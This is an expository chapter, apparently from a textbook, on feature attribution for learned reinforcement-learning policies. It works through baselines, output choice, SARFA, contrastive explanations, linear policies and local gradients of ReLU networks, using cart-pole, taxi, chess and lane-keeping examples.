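# Feature attribution for learned policies and the limits of post-hoc explanation

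## Learned policies and what a feature attribution says about them

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining one output of a trained model by giving each part of the input a number for its share in that output. Researchers developed many of these methods for classifiers, which sort things such as images or loan applications into categories, and later applied them to policies. A policy is the rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. Reinforcement learning produces policies by trial and error and often stores them in neural networks too large for anyone to read.

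### A balancing task and its vocabulary

*Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto (2018), reduces the formal problem to three signals in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step the agent receives a state, which represents its situation, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number.

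Cart-pole is a small task with all of these parts. A pole is hinged on a cart, and the agent keeps it upright by pushing the cart left or right along a track. In a common software version, Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the state consists of four numbers, each of which is a state feature: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The reward is +1 for every step. An episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

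The agent aims for a large return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. The sum usually includes a discount, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^(k−1), where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the return in cart-pole is the number of steps left in the episode. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. The state value V(s) is the expected return from s onwards if the agent follows π. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows π after that. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as the benefit of taking action a once and then returning to the policy, compared with following the policy throughout.

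Suppose the pole is leaning right and falling further. Pushing right brings the cart back under the pole, and the policy then keeps the pole up for another 400 steps on average. After a push left, the pole stays up for only 20 more steps on average. (These figures are invented.) If the policy pushes right with probability 0.9, the state value is 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 20 = 362. The advantage of pushing right is then 400 − 362 = 38, and the advantage of pushing left is 20 − 362 = −342.

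These numbers rank the two pushes but do not show which of the four readings the ranking depends on. An agent's cumulative reward shows even less. *STACHE* (2025), which presents a method for explaining single actions, describes a taxi agent that generally performs well but then steers into a wall. The cumulative reward does not show why it did so.

### From observation to action in a deep network

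A person could write a one-line cart-pole policy that pushes right when 10 × angle + 4 × angular velocity is above zero and left otherwise. Anyone who reads that line knows the whole policy, including that it ignores the cart's position.

Some policies work from images. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes DQN, a network trained to play seven video games from the screen and small by current standards. Preprocessing turns each frame of 210 by 160 pixels grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84. The input is a stack of the last four such frames, or 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the frames are stacked because one still image does not show movement. Every screen position therefore occurs four times in the input, and an attribution method has to divide the credit for a moving ball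 among four moments.

The first layer slides 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels over the stack to produce maps of local patterns, and the second slides 32 filters of 4 by 4 over those maps. A layer of 256 units combines the results, and the last layer outputs one Q-value per action, for between 4 and 18 actions depending on the game. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except when it moves at random during training to explore. Other algorithms train a network to output action probabilities directly.

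With 18 actions, the network has about 680,000 weights, and anyone who has the file can print them all. They are hard to interpret because roughly 9,200 units output zero whenever their input is negative, and the set of units at zero changes with the picture. As long as that set stays fixed, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the 28,224 pixels plus a constant. When a unit switches, the coefficients in that sum change, so a reader would need a separate formula for each combination of active units, with 28,224 coefficients for every action.

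### Attributions and their baselines

A feature attribution assigns one number to each state feature, for one output at one state. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define it formally in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Let F be the function that computes the output, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the input, and x′ a baseline input. An attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x) relative to x′. For a policy, the explained output F(x) may be an action's probability, its Q-value, or the difference in either quantity between two actions.

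The attribution uses a baseline because blaming a cause implies a comparison with a case where the cause is absent. Sundararajan and colleagues also want the contributions to add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output on the input x and on the baseline x′. They call this property completeness.

The one-line cart-pole policy shows how attributions depend on the baseline. When the pole is at 0.10 radians, just under 6 degrees, and swinging back at −0.05 radians per second, the score is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the policy pushes right. Against a baseline of an upright, motionless pole, whose score is 0, the angle receives +1.0, the angular velocity −0.2, and both cart readings 0. Against a baseline of a pole at 0.08 radians with the same angular velocity, whose score is 0.6, the angle receives +0.2 and everything else 0. The policy, the state and the output are the same in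 both cases, but someone who saw only the second list might conclude that the policy ignores angular velocity.

For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the neutral baseline. Control tasks often lack an equivalent. In cart-pole, four zeros describe a perfectly balanced pole at the centre of the track, which is a specific and fairly good state rather than an absence of information. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common candidates: all zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, or a structured reference such as a blurred image. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and ask researchers to report the assumptions along with the numbers. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is how the output would change if someone intervened on a feature from outside.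 Most attribution methods can determine this only under further assumptions about how the data arise.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

The one-line policy needs no attribution because a reader can understand it directly. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, contrasts this kind of transparency with post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training without changing it. Lipton also questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear policy with 28,224 weights lends some support to this doubt.

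Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and lists 54 that learn a policy in an understandable form, such as rules, a decision tree or an equation. Another 34 fit a surrogate to an opaque policy. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the policy, either near one state (a local surrogate) or over all the states the policy visits (a global one). Its fidelity is how often, or how closely, its output matches the policy's on a stated set of states, so it depends on which states are chosen. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey with the same title, point out that a surrogate trained on a policy's example runs is based only on the states in those runs and may fail in new situations.

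Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the whole post-hoc approach. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the original model, and nobody would need the black box. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a surrogate that matches the model's predictions 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%. Rudin adds that a surrogate can match the predictions while using different features. For example, if a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data, a surrogate that uses race can reproduce the predictions fairly accurately even though the original model does not use race.

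The argument from imperfect agreement is weaker against attributions than against surrogates, because an attribution is not meant to replace the policy, and a partial description can still be true. The rearrest example is more worrying, because an attribution, like a surrogate, can credit a feature that the policy does not use. Rudin's remedy, to build readable models from the start, is most convincing where the features are few and meaningful, as in cart-pole. For images, Rudin claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

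An attribution needs to be faithful, meaning that it should predict how the policy responds when features change. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness more broadly, as accurate representation of the model's behaviour for a particular input. They note that some of the literature uses "fidelity" as a synonym, which blurs the distinction Rudin draws. They also prove that standard tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two such tests are sufficiency, which keeps only the features in the explanation and measures how far the output drops, and comprehensiveness, which deletes those features and measures the drop.

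Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose a cart has two redundant tilt sensors, and its policy pushes right with probability 0.6 if either sensor reports a rightward lean, plus 0.3 if the cart is left of centre. When both sensors report a rightward lean and the cart is left of centre, the probability is 0.9. One explanation attributes the push to sensor A and another attributes it to the cart's position. Keeping only sensor A gives a probability of 0.6 and keeping only the position gives 0.3, so sensor A scores higher on sufficiency. Deleting sensor A changes nothing because sensor B still reports the lean, but deleting the position lowers the probability to 0.6, so the position scores higher on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct because sufficiency measures whether a feature is enough to support the action, while comprehensiveness measures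 whether the action depends on it.

### How policies differ from classifiers

For a single decision, a policy is much like a classifier, with the state as the input and the action as the label. Milani and colleagues describe feature-importance methods in these terms. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, agree that this similarity allows tools made for classifiers to run on policies, and then list how policies differ from classifiers.

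When an agent pushes the cart, it changes the readings it receives at the next step, whereas a classifier's label for one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of an agent that must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. The agent moves right because it picked up the blue key some steps earlier. If the state includes a feature for the key in hand, an attribution can credit that feature, but not the earlier choice to pick up the key.

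Mnih and colleagues also note that feedback about an action may arrive only after many thousands of time steps, so a Q-value can be an estimate of rewards far in the future. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three things one might explain: the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. Shapley values are a rule from game theory for sharing credit among players. According to Beechey and colleagues, earlier work that applied them to agents often left unclear which of the three it was explaining, and did not explain outcomes at all. In cart-pole, for example, the features that raise the network's estimate of future balance need not be the ones that keep the pole up.

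The most troublesome difference for attribution may be the source of the data. A classifier comes with a training set, which many explanation methods use for averages and typical values. Gajcin and Dusparic observe that reinforcement learning has no natural equivalent. It has a visited distribution, which is how often each state occurs when the policy acts in a given environment, and this changes with the policy. Mnih and colleagues give an example from training, in which samples come mostly from the left-hand side while the best action is to move left, then mostly from the right-hand side once the best action switches to the right.

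A policy's past actions affect its attributions through the baseline. Gymnasium starts every cart-pole episode with all four readings within 0.05 of zero. A good policy keeps the pole near vertical, so its average state is close to upright, while a policy that always pushes left soon tips the pole to the right. If each policy's own average serves as the baseline, a lean of 0.10 radians to the right is more unusual for the good policy than for the bad one. The attribution therefore depends on both the policy's formula and the states its past actions led to. It also depends on the environment, since a longer pole or a steady wind would change the distribution of visited states, and therefore the baseline, without changing the policy's weights.

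Anyone who wants to rely on an attribution for a policy has three questions to settle. The first is whether the attribution describes this policy, so that changing the features it ranks highly changes the output. The second is whether the attribution stays the same when it should. Sundararajan and colleagues, for instance, require identical attributions for two networks that give equal outputs on every input, however different their internal workings. The third is whether the attribution still holds in an environment that leads the policy into states the policy did not meet in training.

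## Choosing which output to explain when there are many actions

Anyone computing an attribution for a policy must first choose which output to explain. The choice matters because attributions for two outputs of the same policy, such as an action's Q-value and its advantage, can rank the same features in opposite orders.

### Brake or go

Suppose a self-driving taxi can brake or go, and both actions have a Q-value of 0 when neither of two features is present. Feature 1, a dry road, adds 3 to both Q-values. Feature 2, a passenger waiting at the kerb, adds 1 to the Q-value of braking only. With both features present, Q(brake) is 4 and Q(go) is 3, so braking is the better action.

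An explanation of Q(brake) attributes 3 to the dry road and 1 to the passenger, while an explanation of Q(brake) − Q(go) attributes 0 to the dry road and 1 to the passenger. The dry road raises the value of both actions equally, so it is not a reason to brake rather than go.

Other outputs fall on one side or the other. Suppose the taxi chooses its action at random, with probabilities from the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each action's score and divides by the sum of these powers. Braking then has probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³) = 0.73. The table shows how far each output drops when one feature disappears and the other stays.

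| Explained output | Both features present | Drop without the dry road | Drop without the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(brake) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| State value | 3.73 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Q(brake) − Q(go) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of braking | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Advantage of braking | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

Both rankings are correct. Q(brake) and the state value concern why the agent expects a good return, and the other three outputs concern why it brakes. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) makes the same distinction and uses the advantage to isolate the part of a Q-value that belongs to the action. However, if a policy always takes its best action, the state value equals that action's Q-value, so the chosen action's advantage is zero in every state and there is nothing to attribute. The difference between two actions' Q-values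 does not have this problem.

### Before and after the softmax

Many policy networks output a score for each action, called a logit, rather than a Q-value, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can be any function of the input. Two networks can therefore have identical probabilities in every state even though their logits respond differently to the features. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes how to alter an image classifier to change the attributions for its logits without changing its output probabilities.

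Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a logit is meaningless on its own. This objection is weaker for Q-values, because the part that all actions share predicts the return. It is strong for the logits of a policy network, where the shared part has no effect on behaviour.

Explaining the probability removes this ambiguity, but it makes each action's attribution depend on all the others. If z_a is the logit of action a and p_a its probability, the effect of a small change in feature x is

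∂p_a/∂x = p_a (∂z_a/∂x − Σ_b p_b ∂z_b/∂x).

*ECSEL* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable classifiers, derives this formula for proportional changes in a feature. A feature raises an action's probability only if its effect on that action's logit exceeds its average effect over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the taxi can also swerve, and the probabilities of brake, go and swerve are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A feature that raises their logits at rates of 1, 0 and 4 has an average effect of 1.3, so the probability of braking changes at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 1.3) = −0.15. Braking becomes less likely even though the feature raises its logit, because the feature raises the logit for swerving by more.

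The same expression equals p_a(1 − p_a) times the difference between the feature's effect on the action's own logit and its weighted average effect on the other logits. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) calls this difference the weighted contrast. The factor p_a(1 − p_a) is 0.25 when the action has probability 0.5 and about 0.01 when it has probability 0.99, so a nearly certain policy gives tiny attributions to every feature. This doesn't change the ranking of features within a state, but it makes comparing the sizes of attributions between states misleading.

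Eriksson and colleagues repeated an earlier team's experiments on image classifiers. In one experiment, on bird photographs, they kept only those in which the classifier gave the second-ranked species a probability above 0.1. On average, this species had 0.288 of the top two species' combined probability. They then blurred each photograph except for the regions that a heat map marked as favouring the second species. Its average share rose to 0.461 with heat maps computed from the logit and to 0.759 with heat maps computed from the probability. The probability maps highlighted what separates the two species, whereas the logit maps for both species looked much alike.

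Whether probabilities or logits work better depends on the attribution method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that one family of heat-map methods did better with probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path did better with logits. It also found that work on attribution often doesn't clearly distinguish the two.

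### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes the brake-and-go problem in chess. In one position, the engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the expected result of every move, so methods that track the Q-value or the state value highlight White's queen.

Their alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), scores one feature at a time for the chosen action:

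1. Remove the feature, for instance by taking a piece off the board, and recompute the Q-values of all actions that are legal both before and after.
2. Apply a softmax to the Q-values in each state. The drop in the chosen action's probability is Δp.
3. Leave out the chosen action and apply a softmax to the rest, again in each state. Measure how far the two distributions differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when they are identical and has no upper limit. Set K = 1/(1 + D), so that K is 1 when the balance among the other actions stays the same and approaches 0 as it changes more.
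4. The score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either of them is low.

In the taxi example the dry road has Δp = 0 and scores 0. The passenger has Δp = 0.23. With only one other action K is 1, so the passenger scores 0.38. Suppose there were two other actions, and removing the passenger also moved the balance between them from 30:70 to 96:4. D would then be about 1 and K about 0.5, and for the same Δp the score would fall only to 0.32. The penalty for disturbing other actions is mild. (Huber and colleagues print K as the divergence itself, which would turn the penalty into a bonus.)

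The score also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the Q-values by ten. The best action in each state stays the same, but the passenger's score rises from 0.38 to 0.67 because the softmax becomes sharper.

To test whether the maps help people, Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with no map, a map from SARFA, or a map from one of two older methods, one by Greydanus and colleagues and the other by Iyer and colleagues.

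| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players with either of the older maps solved fewer puzzles than players with no map. (The paper's text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures.) An explanation of a poorly chosen output can therefore be worse than no explanation.

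In another test, three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA reached an area under the curve of 0.92, meaning that an important piece outscored an unimportant one about 92% of the time. Both tests measure whether the map shows what matters in the position, which is close to what determines Stockfish's moves only because Stockfish plays so well. The tests would be much less informative about a weak policy that chooses moves for bad reasons.

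Puri and colleagues list several limits of SARFA. It cannot assign importance to an empty square, because there is nothing to remove. Removing a piece can also create a position that could never occur. And because SARFA removes one piece at a time, it can miss features that substitute for each other, like the two redundant tilt sensors in the cart example.

### Why this action and not that one

SARFA compares the chosen action with all the others at once. People often want to know why the policy chose that action over one particular alternative, a question that *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases as "Why P, rather than Q?" For a policy with Q-values, the natural output to explain is Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), where a is the chosen action and b is the alternative.

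*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) designs agents so that this difference can be explained. For each action, one network predicts quantities that a person has named, such as the future change in a spacecraft's tilt or the damage to a base. A second network combines these predictions into the Q-value. To explain a preference for action a over action b, the method applies integrated gradients, the path method of Sundararajan and colleagues, with the predictions for b as the baseline. The contributions then add up exactly to Q(s, a) − Q(s, b). This also settles the choice of baseline, which is otherwise awkward in control tasks. However, the designer has to build the agent this way from the start, and the method attributes the preference to predicted consequences rather than to state features.

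One way to shorten the list of contributions is to keep only the smallest set of positive ones whose sum exceeds the combined size of all the negative ones. If the contributions are +5, +3, +1, −2 and −1.5, the +5 is enough by itself, because the negative ones add up to only −3.5.

The contrasts exposed some mistakes. One cart-pole agent near the right end of the track pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position, which is sensible. Lin and colleagues then mirrored the state, and the agent pushed left again, towards the nearby left end. The explanation attributed this push to the pole's angle, which suggests the agent had not learned the danger of the left boundary. They chose these cases as illustrations, so it is unclear how often a contrast would reveal a flaw to someone not looking for one.

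A contrast can also be harder to use than a plain description. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports a user study in which people had to understand a whole policy, either from a complete description or from its differences from a policy they knew. Complete descriptions were generally more effective when they were the same length as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. The study compared policies rather than single actions, but readers of any contrast must keep the alternative in mind.

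### How explanations grow

With d features and k actions, a full set of attributions contains d × k numbers per state. Cart-pole has 4 × 2 = 8. The Atari network of Mnih and colleagues, with 28,224 inputs and up to 18 actions, has up to 508,032, or about 508 million over a game of 1,000 decisions. Eighteen actions also form 153 pairs, but the 17 comparisons with the chosen action are enough to explain why the policy chose it.

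In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) compute each feature's attribution for every action and label the feature with the action it supports most. This reduces the d × k numbers to d labels. In Pac-Man, a pellet to the west might get the label "go west". They then take a vote over the labels, either giving nearby features more weight or counting only those features. If the vote often matches the policy's action, the attributions carry information about the policy's behaviour.

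Chen and colleagues call the rate of matches "agreement". They measured it on 7,419 frames of a simplified Pac-Man with four moves, where random guessing would score 0.25. With distance-weighted votes, removing one feature at a time scored 0.68 and SARFA scored 0.65, while three gradient-based methods scored between 0.27 and 0.29. On the image version of the game, no method scored above 0.40 with either way of voting. For the removal method, explaining the probability gave higher agreement than explaining the raw score in all four games tested. SARFA began to give nearby pellets the wrong direction towards the end of a match, when few pellets were left. Chen and colleagues suspect that K dominates the score in such states, but could not explain why.

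More recent work reduces the number of features instead. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes the policy with one equation per action, each using 16 features. With a constant term, each equation has 17 coefficients, so a game with 18 actions needs 306. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, also compress game images to 16 features and fit one equation per action. A single equation that predicts the action's number would be shorter, but it failed in their game with 18 actions. In one Ms. Pac-Man state, a reader has to evaluate four equations to learn that action 6 has a probability of 0.65. The 16 features come from inside a neural network and have no names, so the explanation is shorter but its terms are still hard to understand.

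When an agent has thousands of actions, even one equation per action is too much. Lin and colleagues trained an agent for a game of this size, a two-lane battle where each action is a choice of lane and a list of buildings to buy. They used 17 named quantities to explain why the agent preferred one action to another. In one lost game, the agent could afford to defend its bottom base but bought only one building there. It preferred this to a stronger defence mostly because of the damage it expected to inflict later in the top lane. The explanation is short because a person picked the alternative action, and a different alternative could have produced a different list of quantities.

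### Commands issued together

A robot's policy often outputs several continuous commands at once, such as a speed for each wheel. One can attribute each command separately, which takes d × m numbers for d input features and m commands, but the behaviour of interest may depend on how the commands combine. Suppose a clear floor adds 0.3 to the speed of each wheel, while an obstacle on the left adds 0.1 to the left wheel and subtracts 0.1 from the right. An explanation of the left wheel's speed ranks the clear floor first, at 0.3 against 0.1 for the obstacle. But the robot turns because the wheel speeds differ, and the floor contributes 0 to that difference while the obstacle contributes 0.2.

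Continuous commands also leave no short list of alternatives to compare with. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) presents a method that searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a better outcome while staying as close as possible to the original sequence, using a distance measure for continuous actions. The paper tests the method on diabetes control and a simulated lunar landing. The result shows what the agent could have done better, but it does not attribute the original commands to state features.

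*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns Shapley-based importance scores to state features for policies that output several commands together. It feeds these scores back into training, where they change how the policy learns. Because the scores help produce the policy, they cannot serve as an independent check on it the way a post-hoc explanation might.

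## Reading the weights of linear policies and local gradients

Attributions are easiest to get from a linear policy, because each of its weights already applies to a specific feature. The policy computes u = Ws, where s lists the state features, u lists the commands, and the matrix W has one row per command and one column per feature. Some versions also add a constant to each command.

The weight wᵢ is the change in a command when feature i rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed. Multiplying it by the feature's current value sᵢ gives the feature's contribution, wᵢsᵢ, relative to a baseline where every feature is zero. The contributions add up to the command, apart from any constant, so they satisfy completeness, which the weights generally do not.

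### Units, normalisation and baselines

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a linear policy for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The policy computes a score for each of three actions and takes the highest. The score for pushing right minus the score for pushing left is

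−1.73 × position + 39.07 × velocity − 0.52.

Velocity has about 23 times the weight of position. But the car's velocity never exceeds 0.07, while its position runs from −1.2 to 0.6. The table compares the two features for a car near the valley floor, at position −0.5 with velocity 0.01.

| Measure | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the original units | −1.73 | 39.07 |
| Weight with velocity in hundredths of a unit | −1.73 | 0.39 |
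| Weight after normalising both features | −0.52 | 0.78 |
| Contribution against a baseline of zero | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Contribution against a car at rest at −0.5 | 0 | 0.39 |

The ranking flips from each row to the next, although the policy never changes. A smaller unit for velocity makes its value 100 times larger and its weight 100 times smaller. The contribution stays the same, so contributions are safer than raw weights for comparing features with different units.

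Normalising a feature means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The normalised weight is the original weight times the standard deviation, so it measures the effect of a typical variation in the feature. The table uses invented standard deviations of 0.3 for position and 0.02 for velocity. If the standard deviation of velocity were 0.01 instead, its normalised weight would be 0.39 and position would rank first. A normalised weight therefore depends on the distribution of visited states as well as on the policy.

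A feature's contribution, its weight times its value, depends on the baseline from which the value is measured. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) gives the example of one feature that ranges from 90 to 100 and another that ranges from −1 to 1. If their weights are 0.1 and 1, then against a baseline of zero the first feature contributes between 9 and 10, while the second contributes at most 1 in magnitude. Yet varying the first feature across its whole range changes the command by only 1, compared with 2 for the second.

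Mania and colleagues use this example to explain why their training method normalises the states. The learned table therefore applies to normalised features, and a reader who wants weights for the raw readings has to divide each column by that feature's standard deviation. The method computes the averages and standard deviations from every state since the start of training, including those that poor early policies visited. If a feature has hardly varied, the method treats its standard deviation as infinite, so the feature has no effect, even if ranking the entries by size would put it at the top.

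### Linear policies for simulated robots

Linear policies can also handle harder tasks than balancing a pole, such as locomotion. In 2017 researchers usually trained multi-layer networks for locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose robots range from a three-link swimmer to a humanoid. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* that linear policies came close to the published scores of neural networks on most of these tasks. Mania and colleagues then trained linear policies by random search, which tries shifting all the weights in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then moves them towards whichever policy earned more reward.

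| Task | Linear policy, Rajeswaran and colleagues | Neural network | Linear policy, Mania and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 131 | 365 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,149 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

The last column overstates typical performance because it gives the best result across many training settings and three random seeds. The humanoid scores also need careful interpretation because the reward includes 5 points for every step without a fall, so a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000.

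Neural networks were already ahead on some tasks. After ten million steps on the half-cheetah, random search scored 5,024, compared with about 11,500 for soft actor-critic, a neural-network method. Rajeswaran and colleagues also made the walker task harder by starting some runs with the robot on the ground. Their linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than the neural network's.

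Mania and colleagues repeated their training with 100 random seeds. It succeeded about 70% of the time on every task except the walker, where it succeeded 20% of the time. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. These gaits come from different weights for the same robot and reward, so a large weight on a knee angle in one policy need not reflect what walking requires.

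Making the humanoid's policy linear does not make it readable either. *Asynchronous Federated Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Updates* (2024) lists 376 state features and 17 commands for one version of the robot, so a linear policy for it has 376 × 17 = 6,392 weights. Reading them at one per second takes an hour and 47 minutes. The paper's neural network for the same robot has about 725,000 weights.

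Kohler and colleagues suggest measuring a policy's readability by how long it takes to compute an action and how much space it takes up, with every operation written out in plain code. The Mountain Car policy does well on both measures because it has only six weights and three constants. The humanoid policy computes each of its 17 commands as a sum of 376 contributions. Its separate weights are hard to interpret because many of the readings describe the same moving limbs and tend to change together.

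### Three policies that act alike

For example, suppose a vehicle steers itself towards the middle of a lane. One sensor measures its sideways distance p from the middle, and another measures its sideways velocity v. A camera uses a painted marker to produce a second estimate, m, of the same distance. The marker is in the right place throughout training, so m = p in every training state. The table shows three possible policies and each feature's contribution when p = 1, v = 0.5 and m = 1.

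| Policy | Command u | From p | From v | From m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2p − v | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| B | −p − v − m | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| C | −v − 2m | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |

Policy A ignores the marker, C ignores the position sensor, and B uses both equally. They give the same command in every state where m = p, so the vehicle follows the same path and earns the same rewards under all three until the marker moves.

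Anyone with the policy's file can read off which of the three it is, but a log of states and commands is not enough to tell. One could fit the formula ap + bv + cm to the log by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. Because m = p, the formula reduces to (a + c)p + bv, so the error depends only on b and the sum a + c. Every choice with b = −1 and a + c = −2, including A, B and C, fits perfectly, however long the log from the same environment is.

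Statistical software often breaks such ties with a ridge penalty, which adds λ(a² + b² + c²) to the error for some small λ. The squared weights sum to 5 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C. Splitting the −2 equally between a and c gives the smallest sum, so the fit returns B's weights, shrunk slightly towards zero, whichever policy produced the log. For example, if p and v are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, and the penalty is added to the average squared error with λ = 0.01, the fitted weights are −0.995, −0.990 and −0.995. These weights fit the log closely, but if the true policy is A, they assign half of the credit for position to a marker the policy ignores.

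Even this answer depends on units. If the camera reports centimetres while the position sensor reports metres, a weight on m that is 100 times smaller has the same influence. The penalty then barely affects that weight, and the fit returns almost exactly policy C. If everything is in metres and the penalty is on the absolute sizes of the weights instead, A, B and C all have a penalty of 3.

The reward cannot select among A, B and C during training either. Under plain gradient training, the weights on p and m receive identical updates because the two readings are identical. The difference between the weights therefore keeps its random initial value, and whether the policy ends up nearer A, B or C depends on that value.

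### Gradients as local weights

Many policies, like the Atari network, use units called ReLUs. These policies are therefore linear, apart from a constant, as long as no unit switches on or off. The states that share one pattern of active units form a region with flat sides.

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, give an exact formula for the weights in each region. For a network with two hidden layers they are

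w = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight tables of the successive layers. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal tables with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The product w is also the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each feature. Inside a region the gradient is therefore exact, and anyone with the network can compute it for the current state in a moment.

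*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) calls a full list of regions "wildly impractical" for networks of ordinary size. Even a toy network that Sudjianto and colleagues describe, with two inputs and six hidden units, has 22 regions.

At the edge of a region the command is continuous but the weights can jump. Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle steers harder once it is more than 1 metre to one side:

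u = −p − v − 4 × max(0, p − 1).

At p = 0.99 and v = 0, the command is −0.99 and the local weight on p is −1. At p = 1.01, the command is almost the same, −1.05, but the local weight is −5. Explanations computed at these two positions, 2 centimetres apart, would give weights that differ fivefold, and both would be correct for small changes in position.

The jump also means that the local weight times the feature's value no longer gives the feature's contribution. At p = 1.01 this product is −5 × 1.01 = −5.05, but moving p from 0 to 1.01 changes the command by only −1.05. The difference arises because the outer region's linear function includes a constant of 4, which the product leaves out. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives a complete attribution only if the baseline is in the same region as the state, or if the two regions have the same constant.

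Sometimes a feature's weight even changes sign. *Linear Iterative Feature Embedding* (2021) reports sign changes among the 47 regions of a network fitted to bicycle rentals. Such reversals can be correct. For example, a controller swinging a hanging pendulum upright has to push with the motion near the bottom to gain speed and against it near the top to slow down. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) describes a policy, equivalent to a ReLU network with one hidden layer, that learned a swing-up task by using different linear rules in different parts of the state space. Averaging its local weights on velocity could give a value near zero and wrongly suggest that velocity is unimportant.

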